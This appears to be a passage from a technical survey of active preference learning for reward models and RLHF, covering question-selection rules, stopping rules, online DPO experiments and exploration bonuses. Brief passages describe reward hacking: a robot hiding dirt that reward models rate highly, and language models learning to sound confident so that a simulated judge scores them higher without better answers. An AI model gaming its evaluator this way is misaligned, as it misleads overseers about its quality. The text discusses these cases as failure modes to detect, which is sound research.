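Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a cheaper way to avoid useless questions. The designer chooses a function $f(r,r')$ that measures how alike two rewards are in their effects. The agent then asks the question that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{r,r'\mid q}\left[f(r,r')\right],$$

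where $r$ and $r'$ are two rewards drawn independently from its belief after answer $q$. Once all the remaining rewards agree in the way that $f$ measures, there is nothing left to ask.

For the box of papers, let $f$ be 1 if the same action is best under two rewards and 0 if it isn't. Before the agent asks anything, two randomly drawn rewards have a 56% chance of sharing a best action. Asking about records raises this to 67%, and asking about clutter raises it to 100%. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method in which the agent tries to identify the reward's exact parameters, whether or not they affect behaviour.

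They compare this with an earlier method by Wilde and colleagues (2020), which looks for the pair of plausible rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ that maximises

$$P(r_1)\,P(r_2)\left[r_1(\xi_1)-r_1(\xi_2)+r_2(\xi_2)-r_2(\xi_1)\right].$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the best behaviours under each reward, and the bracket is the total loss from following each reward when the other is right. This loss is 0 for records and keepsakes and 2 for records and clutter, so this method also favours questions that separate rewards when confusing them would lead to worse behaviour. The person compares $\xi_1$ with $\xi_2$, but the agent must first work out the best behaviour for each candidate reward.

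The function $f$ can also refer to situations other than those in the questions, which helps when people can judge behaviour more easily or safely in one setting than in another. Ellis and colleagues tested this with simulated answers in three experiments:

- In an artificial task, the reward depended on 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently after training.
- A simulated robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon from questions about one model of arm, then had to use this on another model.
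- A program learned what makes a Reddit comment well written from questions about a veterinary forum, then had to rank comments in a philosophy forum.

Their method beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. But the designer has to know something about the new setting, and the best choice of $f$ isn't always obvious. On the Reddit task, a version built to predict people's answers matched rankings better than the version built to match them.

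### When to stop asking

Answering questions takes people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty $c(Q)$ from each question's information gain. The robot stops asking as soon as no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. In simulations, this rule stopped the questioning at close to the best time.

The proof that stopping is optimal at that point compares stopping with asking a fixed number of further questions. A robot that can decide after each answer whether to ask another question sometimes does slightly better by continuing. For example, if every question about the box costs 0.94 bits, no single question is worth asking on its own. But asking about records, and then about keepsakes only if the answer is no, gains 1.585 bits at an expected cost of 1.567 bits.

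A larger problem is that the rule measures the benefit of a question in bits. Suppose the manager has said that the papers aren't clutter. The robot still needs one bit of information to know why they matter, so it will ask again if the penalty for asking is less than one bit, even though it will keep the box whatever the answer is. Under a rule based on the value of information, the robot would stop asking, and the designer could state the penalty for a question in the same units as the reward.

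### Comparing reward functions instead of clips

An agent can also ask about things other than pairs of clips. Designers often adjust a reward by hand until the agent behaves well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this trial and error into a series of questions.

In one example, Alice is setting up an agent to buy plane tickets. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. When she rewards only low prices, the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one. Later, when different flights are available, it buys an overnight ticket she would have rejected.

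Her final reward function shows only which flight she considers best among those on offer. Active Inverse Reward Design also asks about options that are not the best. It might offer her two reward functions that both ignore layovers, one of which would buy the $6 flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. When she picks the second, the agent learns how much she dislikes overnight flights. It assumes that she chooses reward function $w$ with a probability proportional to

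$$\exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\text{behaviour under } w)\right]\right),$$

where $r^*$ is her true reward and $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses. It then updates its belief with Bayes' rule and picks the next question by information gain. In another version, Alice sets the weights of a few features herself while the program fixes the rest.

In simulations, choosing repeatedly from small sets of reward functions outperformed a single choice from all of them after about five questions, even when the sets were random. Selecting the sets by information gain improved the results further, and its advantage over random questions grew with time, probably because a random question rarely reduces the little uncertainty that remains.

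The agent could also learn a reward with hundreds of interactions between features, even though Alice only chose between simple rewards. When Mindermann and colleagues made the agent assume that the true reward was also simple, it became confident and did badly in new situations.

The method was not tested on real people. It also can't learn about anything missing from the training environment. If none of the training flights is overnight, every candidate reward function leads to a daytime flight, and Alice's choices give no information about her preferences for overnight ones.

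### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that isn't limited to asking about existing clips. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, then uses the model to generate new trajectories. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent acts on the learned reward only after this questioning is over.

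To invent a trajectory $\tau$, ReQueST maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$. The second term favours trajectories that the environment model considers likely, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic they have to be. The first is one of four acquisition functions, which ReQueST uses in turn:

- **Uncertainty** produces behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.
- **High predicted reward** produces what the reward model considers best, so that the person can reject anything it overrates.
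- **Low predicted reward** produces what the model considers unsafe, which supplies examples of danger that ordinary behaviour rarely contains.
- **Novelty** produces behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled.

Asking people about behavior with high predicted reward can expose errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares, which disagreement and information gain both miss. For example, ReQueST would show the manager a clip of the robot hiding dirt if its predicted reward were high, even if the reward models all agreed.

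Reddy and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task with simulated users. In training, the agent started in one corner, near its goal, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, beside a trap. Clips from training almost never showed the trap, and reward models trained on them predicted high reward for going past the goal towards the far corner. Agents using these models fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST generated positions in the far corner for the simulated user to label, and the resulting agent never entered the trap.

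This task was a sanity check designed to favour invented behaviour. When the training and test conditions were the same, ReQueST did no better than ordinary clips at navigation and at recognising handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse. It helped in a car-racing game where the conditions also matched, mainly because the ordinary clips were too similar to each other and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

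The best value of $\lambda$ also differed between tasks. Navigation needed unrealistic jumps to places that the agent couldn't otherwise reach, while car racing worked best with fully realistic clips. A less realistic clip may be more informative in theory, but people may not understand it, and the agent may never encounter anything like it.

Generating examples of dangerous behaviour is safer than trying it, but ReQueST first has to learn how the environment works. Reddy and colleagues had the agent act randomly to learn this, which could itself cause accidents, and suggest using safe demonstrations instead. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST to a simulated 3D environment and found about a tenth as many unsafe behaviours as reinforcement learning typically involves. It remained unclear whether this would carry over to real robots.

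### Aiming questions at gaps in earlier teaching

People often teach a robot by demonstration before it asks them anything. They can't attend to everything at once, so they demonstrate some features of the task carefully and others carelessly. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a mug may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people.

A standard active learner bases its initial belief on everything the person has taught it so far. It may wrongly conclude, for example, that the distance to people hardly matters, and then use its first questions to correct that mistake. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, avoid this by dividing the features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about the features that the person taught well. It discards what it learned about the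 neglected features, which makes it fully uncertain about them. It assumes a weight near zero for features that are probably irrelevant. Choosing questions by information gain then produces pairs of clips that differ in the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on those.

Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, each time with one or two features neglected in the demonstrations. After five questions, the new starting belief gave 13.0% better results on average than the standard method. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. In that case, the arm was carrying a kitchen utensil, and the neglected features were the utensil's distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

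In a study with 12 people, the new starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects. People found questions with explanations easier and less tiring but didn't clearly prefer them overall. Some said they would rather balance all the features themselves. The robot was told which features were neglected, so the study doesn't test whether it can identify them itself. In simulation, when the robot was wrong about which features were neglected, it discarded correct information and began with a worse starting belief.

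Explanations can also become harmful if the robot keeps giving them. In simulation with a single neglected feature, results improved over the first few questions and then declined. A person who looks only at the distance to people gives the robot no information about how to weigh it against the distance to the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest directing the person's attention to more features as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

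### Exploring to find something worth asking about

The first of the agent's two choices, what behaviour to produce, matters most when it can neither invent clips nor draw on a large collection of them. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use uncertainty for both choices. Their agent learns a model of how its environment responds and uses it to plan $H$ steps ahead. It looks for the sequence of actions that maximises the expected value of

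$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\mu^{r}+\lambda_r\sigma^{r}+\lambda_d\sigma^{d}\right)+\gamma^{H}\left(\mu^{q}+\lambda_q\sigma^{q}\right).$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward at each step and $\mu^q$ is the predicted reward after the plan ends. The three $\sigma$ terms are bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment's response and the long-term value. The agent takes the first action in the plan and then plans again. When it picks pairs of clips for comparison, it favours those whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. Once it has used up its questions, it stops planning this way and follows a policy trained on the learned reward.

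Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer and using a hammer, with a program answering from the true reward. They measured the success rate averaged over the whole of training, so learning sooner counts as well as ending up better. Removing one component at a time gave these averages:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
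| No bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| No bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of pairs | 69.3% |
| None of these components | 62.6% |

The full UBP2 method is clearly better than the version without any of these components. It also beat RUNE, an earlier method that averaged 60.8% and adds a bonus for reward uncertainty but doesn't plan. Removing the reward bonus from UBP2 lowers its score by only 0.6 points, which is small given how much the results vary between runs. Most of the benefit comes from learning how the environment works and from choosing better pairs. Reward uncertainty is still used to choose the pairs, but this experiment gives little evidence that it is an important guide to exploration.

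Sometimes an agent can work out which comparison to ask for but not how to produce it. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive robots whose users care about outcomes such as the energy it takes to move. The robot can choose its control settings, but it can't tell how they affect a particular person until that person tries them. When it chooses settings to produce a precise difference in outcomes, the person may therefore end up comparing quite different outcomes.

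The method jointly learns how the settings affect the person and what the person prefers. For each possible setting, it predicts the outcome and the person's answer, updates both models as if those predictions had come true, and checks how much uncertainty would remain across a range of other useful comparisons. In simulations with 30 artificial users, it needed significantly fewer questions to learn their preferences than ordinary information gain did, and it predicted the settings' effects on them just as accurately.

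### Why random questions can do better

Disagreement, the most widely used acquisition function, has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and reported that on some tasks it "actually impairs performance" compared with random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether actively chosen pairs bring consistent gains over random ones for language models trained with online DPO, and finds that they do not.

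Part of the problem may be noise in the scores. Christiano and colleagues usually used three reward models, and the variance of three predictions typically has a relative error of about 100%. If a program keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pairs, it will have overestimated the disagreement on many of them by chance.

Some high-scoring pairs are unanswerable. Reward models tend to disagree about strange or confusing clips, which people also find hard to judge. Choosing questions by information gain should avoid these clips, but only if the agent's model of human error accounts for how hard they are to judge. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, answers are noisy when two rewards are close, but not when a clip is too short to follow. If the reward models each predict a clear winner but disagree about which clip it is, the question scores highly, and the agent treats a person's guess as strong evidence.

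Other questions have no bearing on what the agent will do. The question about records was one example. Another would be asking people to make a long series of comparisons between ways of falling over when the robot has already learned to stay upright. The reward models may disagree about these indefinitely, because the differences are real, but no answer will change how the robot walks.

Selecting questions also makes the training data unrepresentative. Suppose the cleaning robot spends 1% of its time stuck against a door, and half the questions are about those moments. A reward model of limited size will then fit people's preferences about being stuck at the expense of their preferences about ordinary cleaning. Christiano and colleagues suspected a similar imbalance when real people answered at an uneven pace, which may have concentrated their judgements in a narrow range of situations.

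Random pairs avoid this because they reflect what the agent usually does. They can also be used to estimate the reward model's accuracy. If the model predicts 90% of the answers to random pairs correctly, it should do about as well on other pairs of the same kind. Its accuracy on pairs selected for being difficult doesn't show how well it will do on typical ones. A developer who lets the agent choose its questions therefore still needs to set aside some random ones to test the reward model.

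## What active data collection saves in language-model training

Choosing questions by disagreement has a mixed record, but Asghari and colleagues used this method to train a language model in 2026. Fewer than 20,000 comparisons improved the model as much as 200,000 did in offline training. Choosing questions this way accounts for only part of the saving, and a program made all the comparisons.

### Four ways to use the same comparisons

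The experiment started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The model could already follow instructions but had not yet learned from preferences. Asghari and colleagues trained it on 200,000 different prompts about writing, coding, science and other subjects, in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The test score is a win rate, which is the simulated rater's average estimate of the chance that the trained model's response beats the starting model's.

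Of the four methods, offline training collects comparisons once, periodic training collects them in rounds, and online training collects them continually. The fourth, information-directed exploration, is online training with a different way of choosing which responses to compare. For each prompt, the current policy generates sixteen responses, which make 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the winner of each pair, and the rater sees the pair on which the predictions vary most.

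One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. Before any training, the predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs at random can easily waste a question on two answers that mean the same thing.

The policy also trains on more than the pairs that raters compare. For each prompt, it trains on the pair the rater saw and on the two responses with the highest and lowest predicted reward. It then trains on another 64 prompts using only the reward model's scores.

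### A nudge that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse but gives a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each training signal. When the program compares response $y$ with response $y'$, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

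$$\left(p(y \text{ preferred to } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

minus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's recent parameters. Here $p$ is the reward model's prediction.

Suppose the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.2 for $y$ and −0.2 for $y'$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an illustrative value, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. The policy still shifts towards $y$, but the positive signal for $y$ is now stronger than the negative signal for $y'$.

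Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge, a positive constant added to every signal, works, but they don't explain why. In standard policy-gradient learning, such a constant has no effect on average, because raising the probability of some responses lowers that of others. In this experiment, however, the policy generates candidate responses using only the five most probable tokens at each step. The nudge therefore moves probability towards those tokens and away from the thousands that the policy never samples. This may stop the policy from drifting towards text that nobody has judged, as offline policies tend to do.

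### A measured tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did particularly well. Its tenfold saving comes from the whole method: fresh responses, continual updates, the nudge and the choice of questions. Online training with random pairs lacks only the choice of questions and the uncertainty model behind it. Asghari and colleagues give the tenfold figure only against offline training, so that figure doesn't measure the benefit of active selection alone.

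The offline policy also trained without the nudge, although the program kept the policy's best saved version, which gives some protection against a collapse late in training. The active method saves comparisons but not computation, since it generates sixteen responses for every question.

The thousandfold figure is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons:

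$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of comparisons at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. If the curves are extended, information-directed exploration with a million comparisons would match offline training with a billion. This increase in the saving, from tenfold to a thousandfold, requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one.

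A billion comparisons is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, so a small error in the offline curve's slope would change the estimate greatly. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%, but the win rate of a fixed-size model may level off well before that.

### Double Thompson sampling in the 2024 study

The learning curves did level off in the same group's earlier study. Dwaracherla and colleagues never trained the language model itself. A small model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned to pick the best one. They compared four ways of choosing which two responses to show the rater:

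- **Passive exploration** takes two responses at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** takes the pair with the greatest variance in predicted choice, as the 2026 method does.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one plausible reward from the ensemble and takes the response that scores highest under it. It then draws again until another plausible reward favours a different response.

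Suppose two rewards are equally plausible and the model has written four responses:

| Response | Score under reward 1 | Score under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 1 |

The chance that A beats B is 73% under reward 1 and 27% under reward 2. The chance that C beats D is 95% under one reward and 5% under the other. Infomax therefore selects C and D for comparison, because the predictions differ most for that pair, even though the agent would never use either response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B because only these two can be the best.

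Double Thompson sampling performed best, needing only about a tenth as many comparisons to match passive exploration's result after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to questions like the one about C and D. They attribute the levelling off to the limited capacity of the reward model, in which they trained only a small network on top of Gemini Nano.

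Asghari and colleagues returned to the variance rule but did not compare it with double Thompson sampling. The rule's weakness may matter less in their experiment because the policy improves throughout. As the policy stops producing responses like C and D, fewer useless pairs remain to choose from.

### What the simulated rater can test

The rater in the 2026 experiment is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, converts the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and picks the winner at random with that probability. The rater is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter learner, so the learner can't simply reproduce it. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can learn complicated preferences from noisy answers.

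The simulation doesn't test what happens when the learner is wrong about how people answer, because the learner interprets each choice with the same Bradley–Terry formula that produced it. The simulated rater never gets tired and judges unusual pairs as easily as ordinary ones. A person might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which the formula can't represent.

Dwaracherla and colleagues checked their simulated rater, based on Gemini Pro, against real people's choices. It predicted about 75% of new comparisons correctly. Its two answers to a repeated question matched only 62% of the time on average, which they liken to asking two different people.

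The simulated rater in the 2026 experiment also calculated the final win rates. If it overrates confident answers, the policy can learn to sound confident and raise its win rate without giving better answers. A method that needs fewer comparisons to learn the rater's preferences may also learn the rater's mistakes sooner.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* shows that such a score can be misleading. Some small language models trained on a weak judge's choices won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over ten percentage points. People might still favor the improvements that Asghari and colleagues measured, but that would have to be tested with human raters.

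### Better reward models without better policies

A question can improve the reward model without improving the policy much. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActiveUltraFeedback* by building datasets with nine selection rules. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote responses. The rule picked two responses, a large language model judged them, and the program updated an ensemble of reward models before the next batch.

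This is active data collection without online training, because the policy being trained wrote none of the responses. Melikidze and colleagues used each completed dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with offline DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They tested the policy on mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2), and the reward model on RewardBench 2.

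Two of the rules are new. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the best response under one plausible reward function with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, calculated as an optimistic score for one response minus a pessimistic score for the other. DeltaQwen, an older rule, always labels the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred over the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so it needs no judge. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.

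The gains over the starting model, in percentage points, were:

| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Policy average | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMin | 2.2 | −1.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 5.5 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
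| DRTS | 5.5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.0 | 2.5 | 13.7 | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, Infomax produced about as good a reward model as random selection but a worse policy. DeltaQwen produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Among the methods that sent the judge only two responses per prompt, only DRTS and DeltaUCB did well on both.

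Double Thompson sampling, which performed best in 2024, did worse than random selection on both measures. It tends to pair two strong responses, which helps an agent find the best of 100 candidates but gives DPO little contrast to learn from.

In the four-response example, DRTS would compare A or B with C or D. Under both plausible rewards, the better response has at least a 98% chance of winning, so the judge's answer would provide almost no information. DeltaQwen uses no judgements. Much of the policy's improvement must therefore come from training on a clear contrast between responses rather than from learning more about what the judge prefers.

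With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better policies than random selection, infomax or double Thompson sampling with 60,000. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full dataset. The ranking of the selection methods also depends on the training method. With the IPO and SimPO losses, DeltaQwen did much worse, while random selection and double Thompson sampling did well once they had plenty of data. The new rules need fewer judgements, but 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

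Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about near-ties instead. Suppose the reward gap is estimated to be between 3 and 9 for one pair, and between −0.5 and 1 for another. The first range is wider, but that pair's winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun therefore rank pairs by their uncertainty relative to the size of the gap. This makes sense if the goal is a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair in a fixed collection. Their guarantee assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that no pair is exactly tied. In their experiments, the rule improved both the reward model's accuracy and best-of-n sampling.

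The negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* is for a different rule, which picks the prompts for which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. The rule uses no ensemble, so it gives no way to distinguish well-supported gaps from poorly supported ones. All the candidate responses come from one policy, so they differ less than responses from 30 different models would.

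Compared with random selection, this rule took about 20 times as long per training cycle and did not meaningfully improve the win rate. It did help a fragile 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that was learning to avoid harmful answers. With one of the judges, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but stayed level under active selection. The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters.

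### An exploration bonus that cancels out

All of these rules choose among responses that some model has already written. If the current policy almost never writes the best response, it probably won't be among sixteen samples. Several researchers have therefore tried to make the policy itself explore by fitting the reward optimistically. Among rewards that explain people's choices about equally well, they favour the one that promises the most. The bonus for a reward $r$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve under it:

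$$\max_{\pi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right\} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus has no effect on the resulting policy. As in DPO, they replace the reward with the one implied by its best policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The bonus becomes

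$$\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log 1 = 0.$$

Suppose the starting policy gives each of two responses a probability of 50%. If a new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the ratios of new to starting probability are 1.8 and 0.2. Their average under the starting policy is 1, so the bonus is zero, as it would be for any other split. A reward model can increase the bonus only by adding the same amount to every score, which changes neither its predictions nor the best policy.

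The proof assumes that training finds the exact best policy for each reward. Li and colleagues show that with some other measures of divergence, the bonus does have an effect, but it favours responses that the starting policy already tends to write. Their own bonus uses the starting policy's probabilities to encourage rare responses more strongly. In their experiments, training with this bonus generally did better than the same training without one.

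This treats rare responses as uncertain ones, which isn't always right. A string of random letters is rare, but every reward model in an ensemble may give it a similarly low score.

### Asking about the wrong difference

Some versions of the bonus subtract the reward of a fixed comparison policy. This cancels any constant added to every score, so the bonus does influence the policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that this bonus can still lead to useless questions.

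In a simple case of their first example, one of three possible responses is correct and worth 1, and the other two are wrong and worth 0. The comparison policy always gives the correct answer, and the starting policy picks among all three at random. With probability 4/9, both responses in the first comparison are wrong, which gives no information about the correct one. The optimistic reward fit maximizes the possible improvement over the comparison policy, so it gives the correct answer the lowest possible score, 0, and at least one wrong answer the highest, $r_{\max}$.

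The next policy writes the correct answer with probability at most $1/(2 + e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$. Both responses in the next comparison come from this policy, so the rater will almost certainly compare wrong answers again. The algorithm keeps collecting these comparisons even though its uncertainty is about how the wrong answers compare with the correct one.

Regret is the total reward, counting the KL penalty, lost by not using the best policy in every round. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, this algorithm loses at least half a point in every round after the first, for up to $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds. Its regret therefore grows linearly, as it would if the algorithm learned nothing. If $r_{\max}$ is 20 times $\beta$, this can continue for about 240 million comparisons.

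Comparing each new response with one from the comparison policy reveals little about which new responses are better if that policy is poor and never changes, because the new response nearly always wins. Suppose the comparison policy's usual answer is worth 0 and two better answers are worth 10 and 8. The answer worth 10 loses to the poor one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the answer worth 8 about once in 3,000, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If the two are compared with each other, the answer worth 10 wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough.

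Li and Yan instead compare responses from the current policy and the previous one, and measure optimism against the latest policy. Their method's regret after $T$ rounds grows roughly like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof covers a single prompt, with answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and assumes the starting policy doesn't strongly favour responses people dislike. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. The result therefore supports the choice of comparisons but gives no useful estimate of how many a real language model would need.

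### Why wide reward ranges made guarantees explode

The two answers worth 10 and 8 illustrate a general problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of winning hardly changes once the reward gap is large, so measuring a large gap takes many comparisons. To estimate a gap of $g$ points with a standard error of one point takes about $e^{g} + 2 + e^{-g}$ comparisons:

| True reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Comparisons needed |
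|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Earlier guarantees for online RLHF had to allow for the largest possible reward gap, $R_{\max}$, so the number of comparisons they required grew exponentially with it. Large gaps are common when a question has one correct answer. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this exponential growth with SE-POPO, an algorithm that never relies on large gaps. It applies optimism to the chance of beating a comparison policy rather than to the reward itself. It keeps that policy fixed for a while and then replaces it with a better one.

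Suppose the best response is 10 points better than the comparison policy's and so wins almost every time. The algorithm only has to find a response that wins nearly as often. One that wins 90% of the time is 2.2 points better than the comparison policy's. A new comparison policy can then produce this response, which narrows the remaining gap, and the process repeats. After about $R_{\max}$ such stages, the comparison policy is good enough that small differences in reward clearly change the chance of winning.

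The number of comparisons needed then grows like $R_{\max}^7$ instead of exponentially. Ignoring constants, this improves on $e^{R_{\max}}$ only when $R_{\max}$ is above about 22, so the result is mainly of theoretical importance. The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the true reward is among those the algorithm considers, that the chance of winning is a weighted sum of known features, and that the KL penalty is very weak.

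Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. On new prompts like those used in training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, XPO, an earlier optimistic method, had 73.0%, and online DPO without a bonus had 72.4%. The gap was larger on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge. There, SE-POPO scored 40.1%, XPO 38.2% and online DPO 36.1%.

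The same study also tested the effect of a weak comparison policy by running online DPO with one response in each pair always coming from the starting model. After three rounds, the win rate on a different set of prompts was 89.4%, compared with 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy. The spread of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds, which fits the idea that the policy had stopped learning from easy wins.

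The tested version of SE-POPO leaves out part of the bonus because computing it required sampling new responses and was too slow. The remaining part makes the comparison policy's responses less likely, which also encourages longer responses. On AlpacaEval 2, SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than those of online DPO.

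## What an agent should do while its objective is ambiguous

An agent can't put off every decision until it has learned the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot finds another box of papers beside the bin, this time with more at stake. Throwing the box away gains 10 points if the manager wants it gone and loses 100 if the manager still needs the papers. Doing nothing is worth 0. The manager always answers correctly, but each question deducts 1 point.

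### Acting, holding back and asking

Let $p$ be the chance that the manager needs the papers. The expected rewards are

$$\text{act: } 10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p, \qquad \text{ask: } 10(1-p) - 1 = 9 - 10p,$$

because the robot leaves the box alone if the manager wants to keep it. Suppose the robot can also keep its options open by moving the box to a shelf. This clears the floor, which is worth 4 points whatever the manager wants.

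| Response | 10% chance of harm | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the box away | −1 | 8.9 | 9.89 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move it to a shelf | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask first | 8 | 8.9 | 8.99 |

In all three cases the papers are probably clutter, so a robot that acts on its best guess throws them away. At a 10% chance of harm, throwing them away loses a point on average, because a mistake loses ten times as many points as success gains. A robot that averages over both possibilities takes this into account, so if it can neither ask nor use the shelf, it leaves the box alone whenever the chance of harm $p$ is above one in eleven.

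Asking loses 1 point, while acting without asking loses 100 points with probability $p$, so the expected losses are equal when $p$ is 1%. If the possible loss were 1,000 points, they would be equal when $p$ is 0.1%.

A strictly cautious robot picks the option with the best worst case, which is the shelf or, if there is no shelf, doing nothing. It never asks, and so never learns, what the manager wants, because in the worst case the manager wants to keep the box and the robot has lost a point for nothing.

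All these calculations use the robot's own estimate of $p$. Suppose the true chance of harm is 10% but the robot estimates 0.5%. It expects 9.45 points from acting and 8.95 from asking, so it throws the box away and earns −1 on average instead of the 8 it would earn by asking. Calculating the value of information relies on the same wrong estimate, so the robot still skips the question that could have corrected it.

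*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot that decides, as it works, whether to act or ask a person a question. In training, it learns how good each action is under many possible tasks. Once deployed, it tracks how probable each task is, and asks a person to choose between two possible next actions only when the expected value of the answer exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation where passengers differed in their preferred lane, speed and following distance, the robot scored higher with fewer questions than robots that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain. People who tried the simulation also preferred its questions and its driving.

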